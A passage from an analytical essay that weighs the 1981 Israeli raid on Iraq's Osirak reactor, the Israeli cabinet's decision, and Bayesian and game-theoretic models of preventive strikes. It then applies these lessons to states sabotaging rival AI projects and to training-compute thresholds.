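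Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 does not prove Tamsett right, because Iraq might also have failed with Osirak intact. However, he could still be right even if the low estimates of Osirak's output are correct. If the reactor had run from September 1981 to January 1991 and made 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, Iraq would have had about 9 to 19 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs. Reiter's reply therefore depends more on the French technicians, the inspectors and the fuel supply than on the reactor's physics. Those checks would probably have stopped Iraq, so Reiter has the better argument.

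Tamsett also quoted the CIA's 1983 judgment that an Iraqi bomb depended "critically on the foreign supply of a nuclear reactor". Reiter objects that the analysts were discussing only plutonium, but in their key judgments they applied the remark to bomb material in general. They were wrong, and the quotation shows only that they had not foreseen enrichment by electromagnetic separation.

A third dispute concerns Iraq's suppliers. Tamsett argued that the raid drew attention to Iraq and made sensitive equipment harder to buy. Reiter finds this puzzling, since the raid revealed nothing new about Iraq's intentions. But Saddam responded to the raid by publicly appealing for an Arab deterrent, and CIA analysts wrote in 1983 that this had made Iraq's Western partners more aware of the risk of supplying it. The effect cannot have been very large, because Iraq went on to buy centrifuge technology from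 West Germany and a high-speed camera from Japan, among other things.

Reiter's weakest argument is that unsolved design problems would have kept Iraq from building a bomb until after the Gulf War, even with plenty of plutonium. Iraq said it decided in 1988 to work on a weapon because it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. If Iraq had been accumulating plutonium since 1981, Saddam would have had a reason to order that work much earlier, and the scientists might have solved some of the design problems by 1991.

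Reiter also rejects Tamsett's suggestion that Iraq might otherwise have spent its enrichment money on a secret plutonium reactor. He argues that Project 182 was probably a reaction to the raid, and that Iraq planned to build it partly with pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from Osirak. Albright and Hamza would disagree that the project was a reaction, since they date plans for such a reactor to before the raid. Even so, Iraq had hardly begun to learn how to make the heavy water the reactor needed when it dropped the project.

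Hamza claimed in 2003 that Iraq would have had one weapon by 1990 without the raid, but that its program after the raid was heading toward six a year when the Gulf War stopped it. His record makes this doubtful, but if he was right, Israel delayed Iraq's first bomb and pushed Iraq into a much larger program.

### How the Duelfer Report judges the raid

The Iraq Survey Group wrote that the destruction of Osirak and Iraq's failure to replace it "compelled" Iraq to pursue a more clandestine enrichment program by the mid-1980s. In *Osirak Revisited*, the arms-control researcher Lewis (2005) quoted this sentence in support of Reiter. Lewis argued that the raid had probably turned a "virtual" bomb program into a real one, and said he would rather face a reactor under safeguards than a hidden enrichment plant.

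The sentence supports the claim that the raid changed Iraq's method and made it more secretive. It is weaker evidence that the raid created Saddam's wish for a bomb, since the same investigators wrote that he had sponsored the 1970s purchases to support a weapons program. "Compelled" is also too strong, because Iraq decided to pursue enrichment in late 1981, when it still hoped to replace Osirak.

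Lewis also claimed that the Iraqi scientists all denied that Osirak was part of a secret weapons program and all dated Saddam's enrichment effort to the days after the attack. They largely agree on when enrichment started, but not about Osirak, since Hamza said he had planned to get plutonium from foreign-supplied plants.

### Reasoning from the 1980s back to 1981

Saddam may have begun Iraq's new effort after the raid because Israel's attack made him want a bomb, or he may have wanted one already and changed his methods when he lost the reactor. Either motive would have led him to recall Jafar, demand secrecy and spend more, so those actions don't show which one he had.

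Iraqi officials gave inspectors the first explanation. But they were speaking after losing a war, to people who had come to dismantle their program, and it suited them to blame Israel. Davis and Kay write that some of these conversations had a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavor, and that Iraq's real intentions at Osirak remain unknown. Jafar's word "catalyst" fits either explanation, since a catalyst speeds up a reaction among ingredients already there.

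Evidence from before the raid is more useful. Saddam told officers and colleagues in 1978 and 1979 that the Arabs needed a bomb, so the raid cannot have created his desire for one. Braut-Hegghammer's narrower claim, that the raid turned this desire into an organised program, fits the chronology much better. Iraqi scientists were assessing enrichment methods before the raid in June 1981, and seven months after it they had an office, a director and a goal. Daragahi reports that declassified American documents suggest the attack may have encouraged Saddam to step up his efforts.

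Iraq's plan after the raid provides a little more evidence about Osirak's purpose. It paired a new reactor with a plant for separating plutonium, which suggests that Iraq's leaders now valued a reactor partly for bomb material. They may have valued Osirak for the same reason a few months earlier, unless the raid changed their minds. The French had stopped Iraq from buying a similar pair in the 1970s, so the idea probably predated the raid.

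Iraq also later cheated at a safeguarded reactor. From 1988 it irradiated undeclared uranium in the old Soviet reactor at Tuwaitha and secretly separated about 3 grams of plutonium. Albright and Hamza wrote for the Arms Control Association that Iraq made the uranium targets in the Italian fuel laboratory. It separated the plutonium in the Italian radiochemical laboratory, which it had expanded in the early 1980s. Israel's suspicion of these laboratories was therefore justified, although its aircraft had left them standing. But 3 grams is less than a two-thousandth of a significant quantity, and no French staff were supervising the Soviet reactor. Cheating on this scale in 1988 is weak evidence that Iraq planned to make kilograms of plutonium at Osirak, or could have done so.

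### The war with Iran

Saddam also had Iran in mind as an enemy, and Iraq had been at war with it for nine months when Israel attacked. The Iraq Survey Group places the start of formal enrichment work "not long after the start" of that war, although by its own dates the work also began soon after the raid. In its key findings, the group calls Iran the "pre-eminent motivator" of Saddam's weapons policy and treats the wish to balance Israel as secondary.

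That finding is about Saddam's hopes of rebuilding his arsenal after 1991, so it does not necessarily apply to 1981. His statements of 1978 and 1979 were about fighting Israel, and he named Israel when he gave Jafar his orders. The war with Iran may have added to his interest in a bomb, but it was probably not the main reason he ordered one in 1981.

The war with Iran sharply reduced Iraq's oil exports, which left less money for enrichment. The program expanded in the late 1980s as the war was ending, when Kamal was taking control of Iraq's weapons industry and the scientists had years of research to build on. These developments explain the pace of the work better than the 1981 raid does, though without the raid Jafar might not have had an enrichment program to expand.

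### If Israel had not attacked

The raid's effect and the reactor's purpose are separate questions. Reiter believes that Osirak was part of Iraq's quest for a bomb but that bombing it did little good. It is equally possible that Iraq had no plan to misuse Osirak in 1981 and that Israel still delayed a later bomb by destroying a reactor Saddam might have used once he decided to build a weapon.

If France had finished Osirak in 1981, Iraq might have tried to make plutonium there, but the French would probably have noticed and stopped supplying fuel. Or Iraq might have left the reactor alone and started enriching uranium in secret anyway. In 1979, CIA analysts expected Iraq to begin some kind of covert nuclear work, but not before the late 1980s. If they were right, the raid brought the enrichment program forward by several years.

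The reactor's fuel is a better argument for the raid than the plutonium it might have produced. France delivered no more fuel after June 1981, so in August 1990 the scientists had slightly less than a significant quantity of uranium-235. Had Osirak been running, Iraq might have had several French loads when it invaded Kuwait, and Saddam could have seized enough for a bomb without building the 50 centrifuges. France might have switched to Caramel fuel by then or kept the highly enriched fuel too radioactive to handle quickly, and Iraq would still have needed a working weapon design. But Israel's defenders have reason to say that an intact Osirak would have made the crisis of 1990 more dangerous.

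The raid probably led Iraq to begin secret enrichment sooner, and it destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to have supplied material for a bomb under French supervision. It is uncertain whether Iraq would have built a bomb earlier or later without the raid. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by up to 15 years. That would mean Iraq was otherwise close to a bomb in the early 1980s, which is not consistent with any of the better estimates of Osirak's output.

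### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

According to the Arms Control Association, almost everyone condemned the raid in 1981, but many people later came to see it as proof that force could stop a nuclear program. By the time Israel was considering an attack on Iran, opinion had begun to shift back.

After Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Jeffrey Fields cited Osirak as a warning that an attack can drive a nuclear program underground and strengthen a leader's desire for a bomb. The warning is reasonable, but the comparison is limited because Iraq in 1981 had one unfinished reactor and no enrichment plant, while Iran had been enriching uranium for years at several sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. An attack therefore could not push Iran from reactors into enrichment the way the 1981 raid pushed Iraq. Critics of the 2025 strikes would have to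 show instead that Iran became more determined or harder to inspect.

Supporters of those strikes face a different difficulty. The 2004 thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* treats time and international attention as the main gains from such an attack, and as gains that Israel could get only once. But other governments did not use the time to stop Iraq's program, because they did not know it existed. Iraq lost its enrichment plants only after it invaded Kuwait, when an American-led coalition bombed many of them and inspectors with unusual powers found and dismantled most of what remained.

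## How Israel's leaders decided on the evidence they had

When Menachem Begin ordered the raid, his evidence consisted of intercepted messages and a list of Iraq's purchases. He had no captured Iraqi records or testimony from Iraqi scientists. His advisers disagreed with one another, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies records "considerable internal debate" in Israel's ruling circle before he gave the order.

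Israel was considering attacks on Iraq's nuclear sites before the debate began. In 1977 it approached Iran about joint strikes, according to Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, but Iran was not interested until Iraq invaded it three years later.

### What Begin and Washington told each other

The best contemporary account of Prime Minister Begin's thinking is *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981), a cable that Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, sent two days after the raid. It describes Lewis's conversations with Begin between July and December 1980. On 17 July 1980 Begin, recovering from a stay in hospital, asked Lewis to his home and talked only about the prospect of an Iraqi bomb. He wanted President Carter to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq before it was "too late". Lewis warned Washington that Israel might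 act alone within six months, perhaps with an air strike.

Lewis brought Begin a reassuring reply on 22 August. Begin answered, "Israel does not intend to rely on promises." On 29 September the embassy reported signs that Israel was tempted to bomb the site under cover of the war between Iran and Iraq. Iranian jets attacked the site the next day. Lewis later became convinced that Israel had planned its own strike and dropped the plan when Iran attacked first, though he inferred this from the timing and from what he had heard beforehand.

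On 17 December 1980 Lewis told Begin that the United States had "no hard evidence" that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, but believed Iraq had designed its program to have that option. Lewis added that American and Israeli experts basically agreed about how far Iraq had got, and differed only slightly about when it could explode a device. Begin had heard this middle position from his main ally six months before the raid. He and the Americans disagreed mainly about how much risk Israel should accept.

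Lewis also told Begin that the French technicians still in the Baghdad area had no access to the nuclear site. Reiter reports that some of them had access to the fuel during the interruption, so either one account is wrong or their access changed over those months. If Begin believed Lewis, he had reason to doubt that French supervision would continue during a war.

That was their last exchange on the subject. Lewis had asked for authority to brief Begin every two or three months, and had urged that someone brief the incoming Reagan administration. According to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, he contacted the transition team himself, but the new administration lost or dismissed his reports. The center believes Begin probably took Washington's silence for consent. Lewis wrote more cautiously that the lapse might have contributed to the decision. Begin said on 8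 June that Israel had decided on the attack "many months ago", so the silence in 1981 may have affected the timing more than the decision.

### The advisers who objected

Rafael Eitan, the chief of staff, and Ariel Sharon, the agriculture minister, wanted to attack. Lewis had no doubt that they kept telling Begin that diplomacy was failing and that Israel would lose its chance once the reactor was running. The cabinet reportedly approved a strike in principle in October 1980, after ministers disagreed over whether to sabotage or bomb the reactor.

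Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence, reportedly opposed the attack because he thought Iraq was five to ten years from a bomb, which left time for other methods. The later estimates imply that Osirak would have needed four to eight years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, which supports his view. But Sagi's estimate did not refute Eitan and Sharon's argument, because the last chance to bomb the reactor could come years before Iraq had a weapon.

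Yitzhak Hofi, the head of Mossad, reportedly also thought the danger was too distant to justify an attack. Work on the reactor stopped after the Iranian raid drove the foreign technicians away, so he and Sagi pressed Begin to call off the attack. Their reasoning held until the technicians returned early in 1981.

Hofi's reported view is hard to reconcile with a recollection in The Jerusalem Post's *When Armageddon loomed*. A member of Begin's staff recalls a colleague telling him, on the afternoon of the raid, that Mossad believed Osirak was on the brink of producing a bomb. The reactor had never run, so it could not have been that close. Perhaps Begin's office had exaggerated a cautious estimate, or the story became exaggerated over the years.

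Uzi Eilam, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, is also said to have opposed the raid, but his exact reason is uncertain. He may have doubted that Osirak could produce a bomb soon. His commission understood that subject better than any other Israeli body, and the better estimates of the reactor's output support that view. If he instead feared the diplomatic consequences, his opinion had no special authority. After the raid, the commission helped issue the booklet defending it, so the booklet is a poor guide to Eilam's earlier advice.

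Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition, made the broadest objection in a private letter on 10 May 1981, urging Begin not to attack. He thought that Israeli officials' timetable was unrealistic, that an attack might hasten the danger it was meant to prevent, and that Israel would find itself alone. He also hoped that François Mitterrand, elected president of France that day, would change French policy. Begin had planned the attack for the same day but postponed it because the letter showed that the plan had leaked.

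Peres was right about the timetable, and Iraq's secret enrichment program makes his second warning look perceptive. He overstated how isolated Israel would become. The Security Council condemned Israel unanimously, but the United States imposed no lasting penalty. His hope that Mitterrand would change French policy is harder to judge. On 26 May the new French foreign minister said that France would honour all the agreements its predecessors had signed, which must have discouraged anyone waiting for a change. By December France was insisting on low-enriched fuel, but only after Israel had destroyed the reactor.

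Peres was also Begin's opponent in the election of 30 June. Lewis thought that electoral considerations were "not totally absent" from the timing, and that a wish to send Syria a message about its missiles in Lebanon also played some part. The election could have mattered to Begin even if he expected no votes from the raid. He knew from the letter that Peres opposed the attack, so he could expect a Peres government to cancel it.

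### The fuel-loading deadline

The argument for acting in June was that bombing the reactor after it had started running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Reactor fuel contains little such material at first, but radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms build up in it as the reactor runs.

Loading the fuel was therefore a convenient marker for the deadline, but the danger would have come from running the reactor. One of the most harmful fission products in the first weeks after an accident is iodine-131, half of which decays every eight days. In a reactor running at constant power, the amount of iodine-131 reaches about 16% of its final level after 2 days, 50% after 8 days and 94% after 32 days. An attack in the first days of operation would have released much less of it than an attack a month later.

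According to Lewis, American officials agreed with Israel that Osirak could start as soon as France shipped more fuel and technicians installed it. Israel could have waited for that shipment, since its intelligence services had tracked the previous one. But waiting would probably have gained Israel only weeks, and it would have risked missing the shipment or letting Iraq start the reactor with the fuel it already had.

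After his 1982 visit, Richard Wilson disputed the claim that attacking the running reactor would have spread fallout over Baghdad, but the United Nations experts could not rule out deaths within several kilometres. Ministers who did not want to kill people in Baghdad could reasonably treat start-up as a deadline for attacking, even if the worst case was unlikely.

That deadline applied only to bombing the reactor, and Israel would still have had other ways to stop an Iraqi bomb after it passed. France could have cut off the fuel at any time during the years Iraq needed to make plutonium. Lewis wrote that Begin's argument about a narrow window was credible if one accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability would be an unacceptable risk within one to three years. Running Osirak for three years without visible alterations would have produced 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, less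 than the 8 kilograms the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. More French fuel could have shortened the time, but bombing the reactor would not necessarily destroy the fuel.

The deadline also does not explain everything Israel did. If Lewis is right that Israel nearly attacked in September 1980, it was ready to strike about nine months before the earliest start-up date ministers later gave. The Iran-Iraq war offered cover then, and the deadline seems to have become decisive only after the technicians returned.

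### How far the evidence should have moved them

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a minister initially thought there was a 30% chance that Osirak was part of a bomb project, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. He then learned of a purchase that was twice as likely if there was a bomb project as if there wasn't. That doubled the odds to 0.86, or a 46% chance. The purchase should have worried him, but he should still have thought a bomb project slightly less likely than not. To go from 30% to 90%, he would have needed evidence 21 times as likely with a bomb project as without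 one.

Israel had several indicators, including Iraq's request for a gas-graphite reactor, the Italian laboratories and the stocks of natural uranium. These were not independent, because a government that wanted to learn the whole nuclear fuel cycle would have sought most of them together, so after the first the others were less surprising. Four independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of two, would multiply the odds by 16 and raise a 30% belief to 87%. If four overlapping indicators were worth only two independent ones, the belief would rise to 63%.

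Counting a weapons option separately lowers the probability of a bomb project further. A minister might have given a 30% chance to a bomb project, 40% to an option and 30% to pure research. If the purchases had a 60% chance of occurring under either of the first two and 20% under the third, after learning of them he should have put the project at 37.5%, the option at 50% and research at 12.5%. The purchases would have made pure research much less likely, but the option would still have been four-thirds as likely as the project. Only evidence that was more likely under one of these two than the other, such as a political order or a team designing a weapon, could have changed that ratio.

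These starting probabilities are invented, and Israeli ministers could have justified higher ones. But the calculation shows why American and Israeli experts could agree on most of the facts and still not settle whether Iraq intended to build a weapon.

### When a strike pays

Ministers could have reason to attack without being sure of Iraq's intent. In a simple model of their choice, a strike is worthwhile if (p − q)L is greater than C. Here p is the chance that Iraq gets a bomb if Israel does nothing, and q is the chance that it does after a strike. L is Israel's loss if Iraq gets a bomb, and C is the harm from the strike, including casualties, diplomatic damage and the risk of wider war.

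Fuhrmann finds that states weigh similar factors before they attack nuclear sites: how threatening a rival's bomb would be, whether a raid could succeed, and what the consequences would be. A history of war with the rival makes its bomb seem more threatening. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Algeria had fought no major war with Israel, which is partly why Israel left its nuclear plants alone. Begin said after the raid that if Saddam Hussein had got his bombs, "Another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people."

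In the first case below, the raid is a real setback, as *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* judged it in 1983. In the second, which is closer to Reiter's view, the raid makes Saddam more determined and removes a reactor that would have contributed little. The numbers are illustrative, with the loss set at 100 units.

| | p | q | (p − q)L | C | Net gain from striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid is a setback | 40% | 25% | 15 | 10 | 5 |
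| Raid makes a bomb more likely | 25% | 35% | −10 | 10 | −20 |

Doubling the loss to 200 raises the net gain from 5 to 20 in the first case and lowers it from −20 to −30 in the second. A leader who is more afraid of an Iraqi bomb therefore has more reason to strike only if striking makes the bomb less likely. Begin's comparison with the Holocaust could not justify the raid by itself.

Better intelligence about Iraq's intent would have affected only part of this calculation. Suppose Iraq had a 50% chance of getting a bomb if Osirak was part of a weapons project and a 10% chance otherwise. Raising the belief in a project from 30% to 46% then raises p, the chance of a bomb without a raid, from 22% to about 28%. If the raid provoked a secret program that raised q, the chance of a bomb after a raid, by more than 6 points, this would outweigh the effect of the new evidence.

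Israel seems to have known least about what a strike would achieve. A senior officer summarised an internal Israeli Air Force study for the Jerusalem Post reporter Arieh O'Sullivan. According to the officer, planners in 1981 had no firm information on how much they could damage the reactor or how long they would delay Iraq's program. He called the information "very partial". He was describing intelligence on the effects of a strike, so his remark doesn't show that Israel was ignorant of Iraq's intentions. He was also speaking while Israel was considering an attack on Iran, and he might have welcomed a precedent for acting without certainty.

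The physical damage was easier to predict. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq had one main chokepoint, so Israel needed to destroy only one facility. But removing a chokepoint lowers q only while the rival has no other route, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which did not require a reactor.

### Two kinds of model

Political scientists have built formal models of this choice in which the state that might be attacked also reacts to the threat. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state that can invest in weapons and an adversary that may not see it do so. If the investment is fully visible, the threat of a preventive strike deters it and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to build the weapons before its adversary can stop it. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

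A simple game shows how attacks on innocent states arise. Suppose Israel learns nothing about whether Iraq is arming, and a strike always works. Israel loses C if it strikes, L if it holds back while Iraq is arming, and nothing if it holds back while Iraq is not. Israel would always strike if Iraq were certain to arm, which would make arming pointless, but would never strike if Iraq were certain not to arm, which would make arming safe. In equilibrium, therefore, both sides are unpredictable. Iraq arms with probability C/L, which makes Israel's expected loss from waiting equal to its loss from striking. If C is 10 and L is 100, Iraq arms one time in ten, so nine strikes in ten hit an Iraq that was not arming. Raising C to 50 reduces that share to half.

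This matches the raid in one respect, because Israel attacked without proof of a weapons program and may have attacked a state that didn't have one. It fits less well in other respects, because Iraq had bought the reactor openly and would have had to deceive inspectors and French staff for years to misuse it. The secret enrichment program that followed is a better example of a hidden investment, but Israel didn't know about that program and so did not attack it.

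*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models two states bargaining over a stream of benefits. Each year there is some chance that one of them acquires a new weapon. The other state knows its rival is trying to get the weapon but is uncertain how far it has progressed. War becomes more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable, because the state gaining the weapon cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later.

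A simplified version gives a condition for attacking. Let λ be the yearly chance that the rival gets the weapon, and let δ be the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. W is the share of the disputed benefits that the threatened state can expect from fighting now, after the costs of war. N is the smaller share it could bargain for once the rival is armed. It attacks if

δλ(W − N) > (1 − δ)(1 − W).

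The left side is the expected loss from waiting a year, and the right side is the most the rival could offer in compensation that year, by giving up everything in dispute. With W at 0.7, N at 0.4 and δ at 0.9, attacking is better than waiting if λ is above about 11% a year. A constant 11% chance each year means an average wait of nine years, so with these invented values even Sagi's timetable of five to ten years might have justified war.

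A constant yearly chance doesn't fit Osirak well, though, because Iraq had almost no chance of making a plutonium bomb in the reactor's first year and a larger one later. Israel could therefore have waited if it had been able to strike later. Bas and Coe suggest that President Truman held back from attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s partly because he expected the Soviets to take a long time to copy the American bomb. They tested one in 1949, much sooner than he expected. Sagi was also relying on a long forecast, and nobody in 1981 could be sure that his would be more accurate.

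In their later article, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model a rival that chooses whether to invest in nuclear weapons and a state that observes its progress imperfectly. Without an agreement, the state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. It sometimes misreads the rival's progress and fights a "mistaken" war. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage a rival to start a program, possibly because a state confident of seeing danger in time will hold off, which makes the early stages safer for the rival.

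Israel watched and waited for years, and it attacked shortly before a technical milestone, the reactor's start-up. But even its own military intelligence chief thought a bomb was still years away. Israel attacked because it would soon be unable to bomb the reactor safely. A model of this case would need a strike that becomes more dangerous at a known date, regardless of the rival's progress towards a weapon.

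The stakes in the models also differ from those Begin described. In the appendix to their 2016 article, Bas and Coe prove that no war occurs in their model after the rival has acquired nuclear weapons. The other state accepts a worse bargain. Begin feared that Israel would be annihilated. The captured tapes, which he could not have heard, suggest that Saddam wanted a bomb to protect a conventional war for territory, a threat more serious than a worse bargain but short of annihilation.

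### Judging the decision by what they knew

Defenders of the raid often point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991, and critics point to the secret program that followed the attack. Both facts concern the outcome, so neither shows whether the decision was sensible or reckless when Israel's leaders made it.

In the illustrations above, Iraq's failure to get a bomb is only weak evidence that the raid set it back. Iraq still gets a bomb 25% of the time if the raid is a setback, and fails to get one 65% of the time if the raid makes things worse. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely in 1981 and then learned that Iraq had no bomb should have raised their belief that the raid was a setback from 50% to only 54%. Iraq's failure also depended on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which no Israeli minister could have predicted.

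Given what they knew, Begin and his ministers did several things well. They spent about five months in 1980 pressing the United States to stop the French supplies, compared their estimates with American ones and heard objections from the heads of both intelligence services. They also understood that waiting carried risks. Their reasoning was weakest on whether the danger justified a raid. When Begin spoke of an Iraqi bomb within one to three years, he was relying on the more alarming of the available forecasts, and his planners could not tell him how long a raid would delay Iraq.

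Begin may also have lacked information that the United States had. According to the National Security Archive briefing reposted by Shafaq News, France had told Washington about its secret measures to block an Iraqi weapons capability, but it is unclear whether anyone told Israel. Knowing about these measures should have lowered his estimate of p, although he distrusted French motives and might have dismissed them as more promises. He had no such excuse for overlooking the possibility that the raid would make Iraq try harder, because Peres had warned him of it in writing four weeks before the attack.

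## What the dispute shows about judging a rival's AI project

When Begin ordered the raid, he knew a lot about the reactor but had to infer what Iraq meant to do with it. Some analysts expect governments to face a similar choice over a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

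They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to overpower all the others. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument as saying that states would launch cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even military strikes on the computers and power supplies that the most advanced AI needs.

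Osirak has come up at least once in this debate. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader cited the raid as a precedent for using force against a country outside a treaty. Another replied that it was not a precedent, because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. That reader still thought Israel had made the right decision. The more detailed comparison below is this reference's own.

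### When leaders might attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might push a state into a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human abilities. The research institute RAND published a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, that version finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

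These conditions resemble those in Bas and Coe's bargaining model. They also concern leaders' beliefs, which may differ from what the technology can do. Begin, for example, feared another Holocaust, while his military intelligence chief thought an Iraqi bomb was five to ten years away.

The newsletter Import AI concludes that a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead. That conclusion isn't in the finding it quotes, and a state that is behind has the more obvious motive, since it stands to lose most if the first to build AGI keeps its advantage. But Osirak partly supports the conclusion, because Israel was well ahead of Iraq in nuclear technology and attacked to keep Iraq from catching up.

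Critics of MAIM doubt that a state could recognise a dangerous AI project in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, agrees that states will act against such projects. But its *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear, that nobody could monitor them, and that sabotage might not stop a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that observing a rival would be harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, intelligence on a rival's AI could hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

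Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable one. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage anyway, and look to "stabilizing measures" to make the situation safer.

Osirak supports the prediction that a state may attack even when it cannot clearly identify the danger. Israel bombed the reactor without proof of a weapons program. Uncertainty about rivals' AI projects may therefore not prevent attacks, but it makes attacks on the wrong project more likely.

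MAIM also requires the threat of sabotage to deter states, and Iraq's history is less encouraging on this point. Iraq carried on after the sabotage of 1979 and the Iranian air attack of 1980, and it moved its work out of sight after the Israeli raid. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford asks whether Hendrycks and colleagues are predicting how states will behave or recommending it. The distinction matters because states could attack as predicted without the stable balance that is supposed to follow.

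However, the Osirak strike is a weak test of deterrence between great powers. Iraq was already fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons, so Israel could expect to survive whatever Iraq did in response. The United States and China could each do the other enormous damage, which should make both more reluctant to bomb the other's data centres but also makes any mistaken attack much more dangerous.

### The data centre as the reactor

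A large AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers over weeks or months. The chips are in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity and cooling. The nearest counterpart to Osirak is therefore a data centre where a rival might train a dangerous model.

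Such a building is easy to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage can keep AI development slow and stable only if states can observe and disrupt one another's projects. According to the paper, both conditions are likely to hold while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but this could change.

Seeing a rival's AI facility would not settle what it was for, as Israel found with the reactor at Tuwaitha. The strongest evidence of Osirak's purpose was what else Iraq bought, such as uranium that no reactor at the site could use as fuel.

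An AI project offers few clues of this kind, because a company that only wants to sell a chatbot buys the same chips, power and cooling as a government that wants a military advantage. A rival's purchases would therefore show the size of its effort but little about its purpose. An analyst would learn more from who gave the orders, who had access to the finished model and whether military officers were making plans that relied on it. Such evidence would distinguish a weapons program from a weapons option, and Israel lacked it in 1981.

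Public statements would be less useful for judging a rival's AI project than for judging Osirak. Saddam publicly denied that Iraq was working on a bomb, so a genuine admission would have been important evidence. AI developers talk openly about building superintelligence whether or not they have military plans. In November 2026 Wang published "Superintelligence is Arriving", an essay warning that people might lose control of the technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called for AI researchers to leave the "default path". A foreign analyst could quote the essay's title as evidence of an American bid for dominance and miss the warning. Israel's ministers made a similar mistake with the *al-Thawra* quotation.

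The shared hardware also means that a strike on an AI data centre could disrupt civilian services. Osirak was not yet running, and no hospital or bank depended on it. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* points out that such centres mainly support civilian services, including banking and healthcare. Damaged transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace.

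Estimates of the time needed to rebuild Osirak ranged from one to five years. In AI, a delay of months might still matter a great deal if the two sides were only months apart, but a rival with other data centres could move its work there.

### Computing in place of the fuel count

Analysts could use Osirak's power and the number of neutrons available to calculate the most plutonium it could have made. They can calculate a similar upper limit on the computing used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

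Suppose a data centre draws 140 megawatts and each chip, including its share of the cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The data centre can run 100,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieves 40% of that and runs for 100 days, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A foreign government could estimate the power draw from outside and perhaps learn the type of chip from suppliers.

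The result depends heavily on how the owner uses the machines. If the observer knows only that between 10% and 90% of the computing goes into training, the estimate ranges from 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. That ninefold gap is close to the tenfold gap between the CIA's two estimates for Osirak. But Iraq could have reached the CIA's higher estimate only by building a uranium blanket that inspectors would probably have seen. The owner of a data centre can switch chips from serving customers to training without building anything.

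A harder problem is that nobody knows how many training operations make a model dangerous. The IAEA's significant quantity was only a convention, but it was based on how much plutonium a bomb needs, which every government could calculate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it gives the developers of such models extra legal duties. Governments have not agreed on how much computing makes a model a threat to other states.

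Any such amount would also go out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. The table shows what would happen if the computing needed for one level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, while the chips and the length of the run stayed the same. The rate is illustrative.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
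|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 47 megawatts |
| 2 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 16 megawatts |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 5 megawatts |

Even the most sophisticated bomb design would have cut the amount of plutonium needed by only three-eighths, but the computing power needed to build a given AI system falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A red line that seemed sensible at first would soon permit the system it was meant to prevent, and a data centre that nobody had thought worth watching could produce it.

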